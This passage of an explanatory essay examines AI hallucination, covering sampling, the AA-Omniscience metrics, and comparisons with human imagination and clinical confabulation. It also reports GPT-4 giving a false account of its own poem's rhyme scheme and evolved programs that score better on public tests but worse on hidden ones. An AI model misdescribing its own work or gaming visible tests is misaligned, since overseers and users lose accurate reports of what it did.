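# Hallucination in generative AI: how it compares with human imagination, and how far it can be limited

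## What hallucination, confabulation and imagination mean

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that a model presents as true, or as supported by a source, when it is false or unsupported. Familiar examples from chatbots include invented quotations, citations of scientific papers that nobody wrote, and wrong dates stated as fact. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report that cited non-existent academic works and contained a fake quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte later agreed to refund part of the fee.

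The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception of something that is not there. Many researchers think the field of AI borrowed the wrong term. Some prefer "confabulation", from neurology, some call it indifference to truth or simply error, and others see a machine counterpart of human imagination. Choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how the systems produce text and what psychologists and philosophers mean by the terms when they apply them to people.

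### How a language model writes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network takes in everything written so far and scores each token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end.

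Suppose someone asks when a bridge opened, and the answer so far is "The bridge opened in". The network might give "June" a probability of 60%, "May" 30% and "October" 10%, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the true month is June, four answers in ten will be wrong, and they will read as smoothly as the right ones. The program doesn't look up the bridge at any point. A developer can connect the model to a search engine, but the search results are only added to the text from which the model predicts.

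A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. With *z*ᵢ for the score of token *i* and *T* for the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If *T* = 1 gives the 60%, 30% and 10% of the bridge example, *T* = 0.5 sharpens them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and *T* = 2 flattens them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. The formula breaks down at *T* = 0, where programs by convention take the top token every time.

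A low temperature does not cure hallucination, although *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of the field by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), lists random sampling among the sources of hallucination. If the network had put its 60% on May, a temperature of 0 would return the wrong month every time. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, sets the temperatures for its tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Ordinary models run at 0, and reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, run at 0.6 unless the developer advises otherwise. Models still give many false answers at these settings.

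A wrong token also affects the tokens that follow it. A model that has written "May" may well describe the spring weather at the opening ceremony. Yang and colleagues call this path dependence, and they note that quality can fall quickly with length if every token has the same chance of error. At 1% per token, for instance, only about 37% of hundred-token answers would contain no errors. The constant rate is a crude assumption, since a month or a surname is much more likely to be wrong than a word like "the".

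The model learns these probabilities in two stages of training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and adjust it to make the actual next token more likely. Much of that text is true, which is why models end up with so much accurate information, but some of it is mistaken, outdated or fictional, and the training objective rewards matching all of it alike.

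After pretraining, a network may continue a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training makes it answer instead. Developers fine-tune the network on sample answers, then often use reinforcement learning, which makes kinds of response that earn high scores more likely. Post-training also strongly affects whether the network ever outputs "I don't know", and according to one account, hallucination occurs because the scoring rewards guesses.

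Most image and video generators use a different method, called diffusion. During training, the network learns to remove random noise that has been gradually added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from noise and cleans it up step by step, guided by a written description. The result is a plausible picture, but as with the sentence about the bridge, the process has no built-in check against the world.

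### The kinds of hallucination

In computer vision, the word "hallucination" first had a favourable sense. Eric Mjolsness used it in his doctoral thesis in 1986, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published an algorithm for "face hallucination", which makes a sharp picture of a face from a blurred one. The algorithm is meant to add detail that is missing from the input, based on what faces generally look like. Police would therefore have reason not to rely on the result to identify a suspect. The unfavourable sense spread from machine translation, where Google researchers in 2017 applied the word to translations unrelated to the source text. By 2021 Meta was warning that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 could hallucinate, meaning that it could make "confident statements that are not true".

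The bad translation departs from a text the model was given, while the chatbot's statement departs from the facts. Yang and colleagues accordingly divide hallucinations into failures of faithfulness, like the first, and failures of factuality, like the second.

If a newspaper reports that a firm's sales fell by 3%, a summary saying they rose by 3% contradicts its source. A summary that says the chief executive resigned, when the article doesn't mention it, goes beyond its source. Both are failures of faithfulness. The survey also counts as unfaithful any text that conflicts with what the model wrote a few lines earlier. One study it covers describes a model that was told to summarise an article at a given place in the input but summarised a different passage instead.

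Some factuality hallucinations contradict an established fact, as when ChatGPT listed the Toronto-born comedian Samantha Bee as a person from New Brunswick. Others are what Yang and colleagues call fabrication, content that looks factual but that no real-world evidence can verify. For example, the data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up the phrase "cycloidal inverted electromagnon" and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT explained the non-existent phenomenon, with citations, so plausibly that she checked whether she had typed the name of a real one.

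Faithfulness and factuality don't always go together. The chief executive may really have resigned, in which case the summary is true but unfaithful to the article. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. We can therefore infer little about how a model will do on one kind of test from how it does on the other, and two "hallucination rates" from different tests may measure entirely different things.

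Whether new content counts as hallucination also depends on what the user asked for. If a novelist had asked for an imaginary particle for a story, the paragraph that misled Kubacka would have been a good answer. New content that the request allows is licensed invention. It becomes hallucination only when the model presents it as fact.

The same distinctions apply to pictures. A model that describes a photograph may mention a dog that is not in it, and researchers test for this by asking yes-or-no questions about which objects the photograph contains. To test image generators, they write a description that names several things, have the model draw it, and use a second model to check the drawing item by item for anything missing or added. A video of the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland made by Sora, OpenAI's video generator, can look convincing to anyone who has never been there, but it has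 a second railway track, trains running on the right instead of the left, and a second chimney on the steam engine.

### Imagination, confabulation and reality monitoring

The philosopher Kendall Walton, who wrote perhaps the most influential modern book on imagination, gave up trying to say what all imaginings have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) still offers a broad definition, that to imagine something is to represent it to oneself without trying to capture how things really are, at present and from one's own point of view. For example, a person who imagines that it is raining isn't committed to its being true, as she would be if she believed it.

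In everyday speech, "imagining" something can mean having a mental image of it or regarding it as fictional, and the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen separates the two. Someone who reads a news alert that King's College is on fire may picture the flames and believe the report, while a daydreamer may picture the same flames without believing they are real. The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because a model can easily produce content like a person's. Even if its imaginary physicist matched a novelist's in every detail, it would remain open whether anything in the model corresponds to treating her as fictional.

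People draw conclusions from what they imagine much as they do from what they believe. In an experiment that Alan Leslie described in 1994, children held a pretend tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, they treated it as empty and the others as still full, as they would have with real tea. But children at such a party do not expect the table to be wet. Tamar Szabó Gendler calls this separation "quarantining", meaning that imagined events have consequences only within the imagined episode.

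Imagining something sometimes affects people as if they believed it. Someone who has been imagining a monster in the closet may hesitate to open the door. Susanna Schellenberg argues that an actor deeply immersed in a role partly loses track of imagining, and ends up in a state between imagination and belief. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to merge the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Either way, people usually know when they are imagining. A novelist, for example, can say which of her characters are real. The debate over AI hallucination depends largely on whether a model that has just invented a scientific paper has any comparable knowledge.

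Confabulation, in psychology and neurology, is a false memory that a person produces with no intention to deceive. The classic cases are patients with amnesia, caused for example by Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. A man who has been in hospital for a month may describe a day at his old office when asked what he did yesterday. He believes what he says, so he is neither lying nor imagining in the way a novelist does.

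He seems to fail at reality monitoring, the term the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced in 1981 for judging whether a remembered item came from outside or from one's own mind. On their account, people have to infer where a memory came from because its origin isn't stored with it. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and more particulars of time and place, while memories of things one has thought up tend to preserve more of the mental effort that went into them. People weigh such features along with plausibility, and sometimes get it wrong, for example about whether they locked the door or only meant to. Quarantining keeps a fantasy apart from belief while the fantasy is going on, but reality monitoring has the harder task of separating the two later, from memory.

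### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test built at Artificial Analysis, is a widely used measure of hallucination. It gives models no documents or search tools, so it measures false claims about the world, not faithfulness to a source. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis uses a different standard for its legal benchmark, where a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

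The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and warn that a wrong answer is worse than none. A second model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that admits uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three published measures are:

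- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, whether it gave a wrong answer, gave a partial one or abstained.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, which is about 12/21, or 57%. Because the 79% and the 67 are both rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

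The 57% is the share of wrong answers among the questions that Fable 5.2 either got wrong or did not answer. Leaving partial answers aside, the model answered about 91 questions in every 100 and got 12 of them wrong, so roughly one in eight of its answers was false. Models have also improved a lot since November 2025, when the best model in the original paper had a net score of 4.8. The leader now scores 67 on version 1.1, even though that version dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

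A model can answer more questions correctly and still have a higher hallucination rate, as an earlier pair of models shows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the older version of the test and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Correct answers also rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed at about 43.

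At the low end of the scale, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%. These rates don't show how much either model knows, because a model can get a low rate just by declining to answer. A program that answered "I don't know" to all 3,000 questions would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested, though even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

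A hypothetical model that gets 5% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 8% would answer 7.6% of all questions wrongly (8% of the remaining 95%), so three in five of its answers would be false. For Fable 5.2 the share is only one in eight, although its hallucination rate is seven times as high. Claude 4.5 Haiku was a milder example when the test first appeared. It had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the list, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Together, the two figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than it got right.

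Developers can also lower the hallucination rate without adding much knowledge, by getting a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. According to the figures in Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B*, the rate fell from about 93% in Liquid AI's small model LFM2-8B-A1B to 37% in its successor, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, while accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%.

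## The case that hallucination is a form of imagination

AA-Omniscience counts every invented answer as a failure, but some people who build large language models (LLMs) think that the ability to invent is what makes them useful, and that a hallucination is an invention given to someone who wanted a fact. Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that "hallucination is all LLMs do". He described LLMs as "dream machines". On his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents shapes it, and the result is useful most of the time. He wrote that people call it hallucination only when the result is false.

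Suppose one user asks for a novel about a physicist and another asks for papers on a rare disease. The model writes both answers token by token in the same way, giving plausible names to the physicist in the novel and the author in the reading list. The second user will search a library catalogue for a paper that doesn't exist, but on this view the fault lies in the use of the output, not in how the model produced it.

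Berry Billingsley and Ted Selker would drop the word "hallucination". In *GenAI-Assisted Fantasies*, a post for Communications of the ACM, they describe asking ChatGPT for literature sceptical of geoengineering. It gave many good suggestions and added a list of works that still needed writing, including "The Hubris of the Stratosphere: A Feminist Critique of Solar Radiation Management". This title is harmless and rather funny as an idea for an unwritten paper, but it would have been a hallucination if ChatGPT had listed it among the published ones.

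People can hold this view and still take errors seriously. According to The Decoder, Karpathy granted that hallucination is a problem in a personal assistant and saw ways to make assistants more reliable. But the argument also covers correct answers. A model writes real and false citations by the same process, so if that process makes the false citation a product of imagination, it makes the real one a product of imagination too. Karpathy accepts this, but then calling the false citation a product of imagination doesn't distinguish it from the real one. The view would be more informative if invention and falsehood also shared a more specific mechanism inside the network, and researchers have begun to run experiments to test this.

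### Remembering and imagining in people

Human memory offers a parallel. The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that remembering the past and imagining the future draw on one system, which they called the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, the hypothesis holds that this system mainly supplies details that people can recombine into possible future events, and that keeping an exact record is secondary. Someone planning a birthday party might imagine it by combining a friend's face, a hall she visited once and the noise of another party. The same flexibility may later lead her to misremember a guest from that other party as having been at hers.

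If the hypothesis is right, people who lose the ability to remember events should also find it hard to imagine them. In 2007 Demis Hassabis, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues tested five patients whose amnesia came from damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure essential for forming new memories. They asked the patients and ten healthy people to imagine ordinary scenes, such as lying on a sandy beach in a tropical bay. Four of the five patients did markedly worse than the healthy group, producing fragments of a scene without a coherent spatial setting.

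Other evidence also supports the hypothesis. *Episodic representation* cites brain scans showing that remembering and imagining use the same core network, and studies showing that children acquire the two abilities at about the same age. *Effect of situation similarity on younger and older adults' episodic simulation* reports that older adults give fewer specific details than younger ones both when they recall the past and when they imagine the future. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why patients with hippocampal damage also have trouble finding their way around, as *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out. One rival explanation is that the hippocampus builds spatial scenes, which people need to remember, imagine and navigate.

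A language model resembles the constructive system in that it rebuilds information instead of retrieving it. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan stresses in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* that a model stores statistical relationships between words rather than copies of its training texts, and builds even its true statements from those relationships. There are exceptions, since models can recite some texts that appeared very often in their training data. Rebuilding could make a system both good at inventing and bad at keeping records.

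The parallel doesn't settle what to call the mistakes. The same brain system may produce both the guest the woman misremembers and the guest a novelist invents, even though one is a false memory and the other is fiction.

### Are hallucinated answers more like stories?

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) offered early evidence that hallucinated text has qualities people value. They use "confabulation" to mean something close to imagination, an impulse to turn incomplete information into a consistent story by inventing the missing details. They predicted that hallucinated replies would read more like stories than truthful replies would.

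To measure this, they fine-tuned a small language model on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and non-stories. The resulting classifier gives any text a "narrativity" score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the text is a story. They then scored replies from three collections of dialogue that other researchers had built to study hallucination. The mean scores were:

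| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies score highest in all three collections, but the gap is smallest in HaluEval, where it matters most because HaluEval is the only collection whose hallucinations all came from a modern chatbot. The gap there is 0.017, about a tenth of the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. The cutoff for the most story-like quarter of replies is also higher among HaluEval's truthful replies than among its hallucinated ones. FaithDial has a gap of 0.10, but its replies came from people chatting about Wikipedia articles, and annotators marked as hallucinated whatever the article didn't support. A person who adds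 an anecdote about her own dog both goes beyond the article and tells a story, so that gap is hardly surprising and is weak evidence about machines.

Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to FaithDial and BEGIN, which estimates the probability that a reply is hallucinated from its narrativity score *x*:

P(hallucinated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.368 + 0.631*x*)))

The probability that a reply is hallucinated rises from 59% at a story-likeness score of 0 to 73% at a score of 1. Between 0.4 and 0.75, where many of the replies lie, it rises only from about 65% to 70%. The link is statistically solid, with 43,842 observations, but the score would barely help predict whether a given reply is hallucinated.

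Their second finding, that more story-like replies are also more coherent, is weaker still. The fit has a pseudo-*R*² of 0.004, so narrativity accounts for almost none of the variation in coherence. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that storytelling causes coherence, or that people benefit from story-like hallucinations. The study offers a hypothesis for the imagination view but little support for it so far.

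### Randomness, and hallucinating on purpose

A more technical argument concerns how programs pick tokens. If a model's probabilities are good estimates, always picking the most likely token minimizes the chance of error at each step. Developers usually have the program sample tokens at random instead. Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, conclude that developers accept more error in exchange for more useful output, and that a limited amount of hallucination is therefore a feature.

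Their best example is a system they built to continue a video clip of a street scene by predicting tokens that stand for small patches of each frame. One setting, top-*k*, limits the system to drawing from the *k* most likely tokens. At *k* = 1, where it always takes the most likely token, the video froze after four frames, or one second. When the system has little information about what comes next, predicting that each patch will stay the same gives the smallest expected error. At *k* = 50, a car at the junction turned left and drove out of view. At *k* = 500, a pedestrian led a horse across the street and mounted it in the middle of the crossing. In another clip, made at *k* = 200, a thin skyscraper slid into view and turned into a pole. They put the useful range at around 50, although it can go as high as 1,000.

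The video result shows convincingly that generation can need randomness, but randomness is not the same as hallucination. Unlike the sliding skyscraper, the left-turning car was one of several things that could really have happened. Similarly, a chatbot can choose at random among many ways to phrase a true answer without adding any falsehood. The AA-Omniscience results also show that models hallucinate heavily at a temperature of 0.

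Fingscheidt and colleagues give a text example that fits their argument less well. They asked a small Llama 3 model which river flows through the German city of Braunschweig. At the most random setting, the model wrote "Ocker", a misspelling of the correct answer, the Oker. When they excluded all tokens with a probability below 6%, it named the Oste, a real river elsewhere in the region. At a 15% cut-off, it named the Oder and then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. They read this last answer as a move towards truthfulness, because the model contradicted its own mistake. One could equally say that the most random setting came closest to the truth. With only one reported answer per setting, the example is weak evidence for either reading.

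Others have tried to increase hallucination. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 pairs of surreal prompts and answers. In one pair, a mythical creature that can taste colours is asked what a supernova tastes like, and the answer includes the phrase "sweet with creation, fiery with destruction". They connected the model to a virtual-reality headset, which turns its replies into speech and floating three-dimensional objects. Ten early users tried it, and several said its odd suggestions had pushed their own ideas in new directions. The study had no numerical measurements or comparison group, so an ordinary chatbot might have done as well.

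Most of what PIP produces is invention that its users have asked for. Its designers want such output clearly labelled, and suggest separate "imaginative" and "factual" modes so that users don't confuse the two.

*Valuable Hallucinations* (2025) defines the inventions worth having as propositions that aren't true now but could be made true, such as a design for a kind of building that doesn't exist yet. Somebody still has to separate these from the worthless ones, and the two best-known successes of machine "hallucination" both depended on a way to do that.

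### Proteins by "hallucination"

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The neural network trRosetta predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) ran it in reverse to design proteins that don't exist in nature. They took the idea and the name from DeepDream, a Google program that keeps altering a picture so that an image-recognition network detects something in it, such as a face, more and more strongly.

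They started from a random chain of 100 amino acids. The network's predictions of the distances between them were blurred, because a random chain almost never folds into a definite shape. A program then swapped one amino acid at random and ran the network again. To measure how sharp the new prediction was, it compared the predicted distances *P* with a background distribution *Q* for proteins of that length, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

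*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The program kept any swap that increased *D*, and kept a swap that reduced *D* by an amount Δ with probability exp(−Δ/*T*). The temperature *T* started high and later fell, so the program became less likely to accept swaps that reduced *D*. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions were usually at least as sharp as those for natural proteins.

The team repeated this 2,000 times, each time getting a new design, and the designs were varied, with sequences almost unrelated to natural ones. They had bacteria make 129 of the proteins. Of these, 27 were well-behaved and had the expected kind of structure, and 21 stayed folded above 70 °C. The researchers worked out the full structures of three, which closely matched the designs. In the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), Ivan Anishchenko said the proteins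 are "just what a computer dreams up".

The method soon improved. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, obtained crystal structures for seven designs. These differed from the computer models by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the length of a chemical bond. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* describes about 28,000 designs, 74% of which passed computer checks for folding. *De novo design of luciferases using deep learning* used a related technique to make scaffolds for enzymes that emit light.

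These are impressive results, but they resemble a chatbot's hallucinations mainly in name. The random swaps supplied the novelty, and the trained network scored the results. What the network had learned did shape the designs, since they were more regular than natural proteins and looked like those of expert human designers. But a high score didn't guarantee a good design. A search for high scores can produce what *De novo design of high-affinity binders of bioactive helical peptides* calls adversarial sequences, which score well for the wrong reasons. Of the 129 designs tested in the laboratory in 2021, 102 did not qualify as well-behaved proteins. The designs were also proposals from the start, so nobody mistook them for facts about nature.

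### Programs that a model proposes and a test rejects

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, is closer to the chatbot case because its ideas come from a language model. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) paired the model with an evaluator, a program that runs and scores each suggestion. They describe the model as the system's creative core and the evaluator as a guard against confabulations.

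One of their targets was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of *n* digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. The problem is to find the largest possible cap set for each *n*. For *n* = 8 there are only 6,561 lists, but there are far too many possible collections to search one by one.

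The researchers wrote most of the program. It goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The model only had to write the function that assigns the priorities. Each prompt showed it two earlier functions, the worse one first, and the heading of a third for it to complete. The evaluator ran the result and discarded it if it crashed, took too long or broke the rule. Otherwise, it stored the result with its score. The system favoured high-scoring functions when choosing examples for later prompts. To keep variety, it kept several separate populations of programs, and every four hours it replaced the worse half of these populations with copies of good programs from the rest.

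FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists for *n* = 8, where the previous record was 496. This took on the order of a million samples, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. A related result depended more on people. FunSearch's first program raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with *n* from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the code, noticed a symmetry, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

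Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, works on the same principle. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model mutates the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results.

### Did the invention or the test do the work?

Without the model, there would be few programs worth testing. Older methods of evolving programs made random changes to code, and researchers had to design the permitted changes by hand for each problem. A language model has learned what sensible code looks like, so its changes are much more likely to work. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought the model made little use of the problem's context, and saw it as a source of varied, grammatical programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

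*DeltaEvolve* (2026) later compared versions of AlphaEvolve's method to separate the effects of its parts. When the system showed the model random earlier programs instead of the best ones, performance collapsed, even though the model could see every score. Performance did not collapse when the system showed the best programs but hid their scores. This suggests that the evaluator helps mainly by determining which examples the model sees.

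Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that much simpler methods can do as well as code evolution. They gave each method $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems. One simple method repeatedly asked a model for a program and kept the best one. It matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run without errors, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. The second result appears to conflict with *DeltaEvolve*, since the second simple method doesn't select examples by score. The studies used different models and problems, which may explain the conflict.

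*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) favors evolution for programs that share out a mobile network's capacity. With 64 suggestions per run, repeated prompting gained little after the first few, while evolution with feedback kept improving. So the value of an elaborate search seems to depend on the task. But all these methods, including the simplest, test the model's suggestions by running them and keep the one with the best score.

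People also did more of the work than the word "discovery" suggests. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation of one problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions. AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tried had improved the best bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but with the new formulation both simple methods and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

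Most of the model's suggestions are also not especially imaginative. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs with more than 10,000 programs. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. The tests also had faults. On programming-contest problems, two of the four systems often produced programs that did better on the public test cases but worse on hidden ones. On one problem, a program that had gained on the public cases lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones.

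Recent models can do some of the rejecting themselves. The Erdős unit distance conjecture is that the number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI announced a disproof in 2026. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* then disproved it again, using a model released before the announcement and no web search. The model was prompted to brainstorm, carry out an idea and review the result, and all eight trials produced a correct or essentially correct disproof. The FunSearch team had considered their method unable to handle proofs because there was no way to usefully score a half-finished one. In these trials, a single model both generated the ideas and reviewed them, which makes the comparison with human imagination considerably better than it was in 2023.

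However, the program that found the 512-element cap set was correct, and the evaluator threw away the broken ones, so these successes don't show that false output is valuable. The ability to go beyond known answers was valuable, and it produces both good and bad proposals. A false citation is like a broken program that reaches the user instead of being thrown away.

### Does creativity require getting facts wrong?

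Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September 2023, saying that much of the value of these systems is tied to the fact that they hallucinate, Tech Monitor reported. He argued that people could already look things up in a database, and that the new systems offered creativity. ITPro reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman* that he called hallucination part of the systems' "magic".

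Oliver Bown, who studies creative uses of computers, disagreed in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*. He asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It correctly continued with "Baldwin Effect", then added a subtitle from a different paper. Bown agreed with Karpathy that everything such a model writes is in a sense hallucination, because nothing in it checks the words against the world, but he drew the opposite lesson. He argued that human creativity combines generating ideas with evaluating them, and that people can imagine freely without mistaking their ideas for facts.

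His other example is a supermarket's recipe app, which suggested a drink whose ingredients would produce chlorine gas and recommended serving it chilled. The recipe was new, but a creative cook would have rejected it.

Defenders of the imagination view can accept most of this. They need only say that one ability produces both the stories and the false citations, not that the false citations are useful. Bown's objection defeats Altman's stronger suggestion that the errors are part of the value, unless developers can't suppress the errors without losing some of the invention. Whether they can has to be measured, and the human example shows only that some minds can. Bown noticed that GPT-4 could already write code, run it and adapt to the results, and he thought the gap between generating and evaluating might be narrowing.

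### Does a model imagine at all?

A deeper objection is that language models lack something necessary for imagination. Langland-Hassan considers three candidates and doubts that any is necessary.

The first is consciousness. The writer Erik Hoel compares AI art to faces that people see in rock formations, because the model means nothing by its output, just as wind and rain meant nothing by the faces. Langland-Hassan replies that artists often credit their best work to processes outside consciousness. Paul Simon, for example, said he tried not to think about what a song should say. But Simon consciously hears the line once it comes to him and decides whether to keep it, so the example shows at most that one stage of creation can be unconscious.

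Dustin Stokes and Elliot Paul argue that creativity requires an agent responsible for what it makes. A snowflake may be new and beautiful, but water isn't creative, because it isn't such an agent. Langland-Hassan answers that a result can be unintended without being an accident. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise because of the tuning, whether or not the player meant them to. Training tunes a network in a similar way, so the model's output isn't a fluke, though one might still give the credit to whoever did the tuning.

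The philosopher Amy Kind looks for self-awareness as a sign of imagination, because we learn that other people have used their imagination partly by hearing them describe how they worked. Langland-Hassan responds that many artists can't explain where their ideas came from. He also asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written for him. It readily listed its artistic decisions, including an ABAB rhyme scheme, though the poem rhymes AABB.

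His positive argument is that if all genuinely creative products come from imagination, and models make genuinely creative products, then models imagine. For the second premise he cites a comparison by Erik Guzik and colleagues, who gave a standard test of creative thinking to GPT-4 in eight sessions and to 24 students. GPT-4's best session equalled or beat the best student on fluency, flexibility and originality. Kind rejects the first premise. She describes a mathematician who finds an unusual solution by steps that feel automatic, without picturing anything or pausing to consider alternatives, and suggests that this is creativity without imagination. Langland-Hassan would rather call the automatic steps imagination too, since he thinks we are surer what counts as creative than what counts as imagining.

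Even if Langland-Hassan's argument succeeds, it applies more clearly to the poem than to the false citation. He leaves open whether anything in a neural network corresponds to imagining something without believing it. But he also observes that a language model has no distinction between what its memory contains and the response it calculates to be most likely. If so, the model has no way to treat the invented paper as merely imagined, and it is more like the hospital patient who describes yesterday at the office than like a novelist.

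## The case that it is confabulation or indifference to truth

Several psychiatrists and psychologists think a language model confabulates, much as some hospital patients do, filling gaps in what it knows with plausible detail without being aware that the detail is invented. Some philosophers think this is still too generous, because a patient who confabulates is at least trying to remember what happened. They call the output bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech unconcerned with truth. Both groups reject the word "hallucination", and on either view a false citation is quite unlike a novelist's invention.

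### Why some psychiatrists prefer "confabulation"

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that a language model can't hallucinate in the psychiatric sense because it has no senses, so it can't misperceive anything. A chatbot that invents a court ruling has received the user's question word for word and goes wrong only in composing the answer. *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a post from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, makes the same argument and adds that the loose use of "hallucination" stigmatises people who hallucinate.

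The argument is weaker for programs that process sound or pictures. OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), the psychiatric researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues think "hallucination" fits this case better, because the program has a signal to misread, even though it doesn't hear as a person does. The same reasoning would apply to a model that reports a dog in a photograph that doesn't contain one.

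Clinical confabulations are usually more ordinary than the term suggests. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome whose doctor asked how her illness began. She said she'd had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. Another patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG needed a scan too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. In the studies the paper cites, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre, and most were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for a single occasion.

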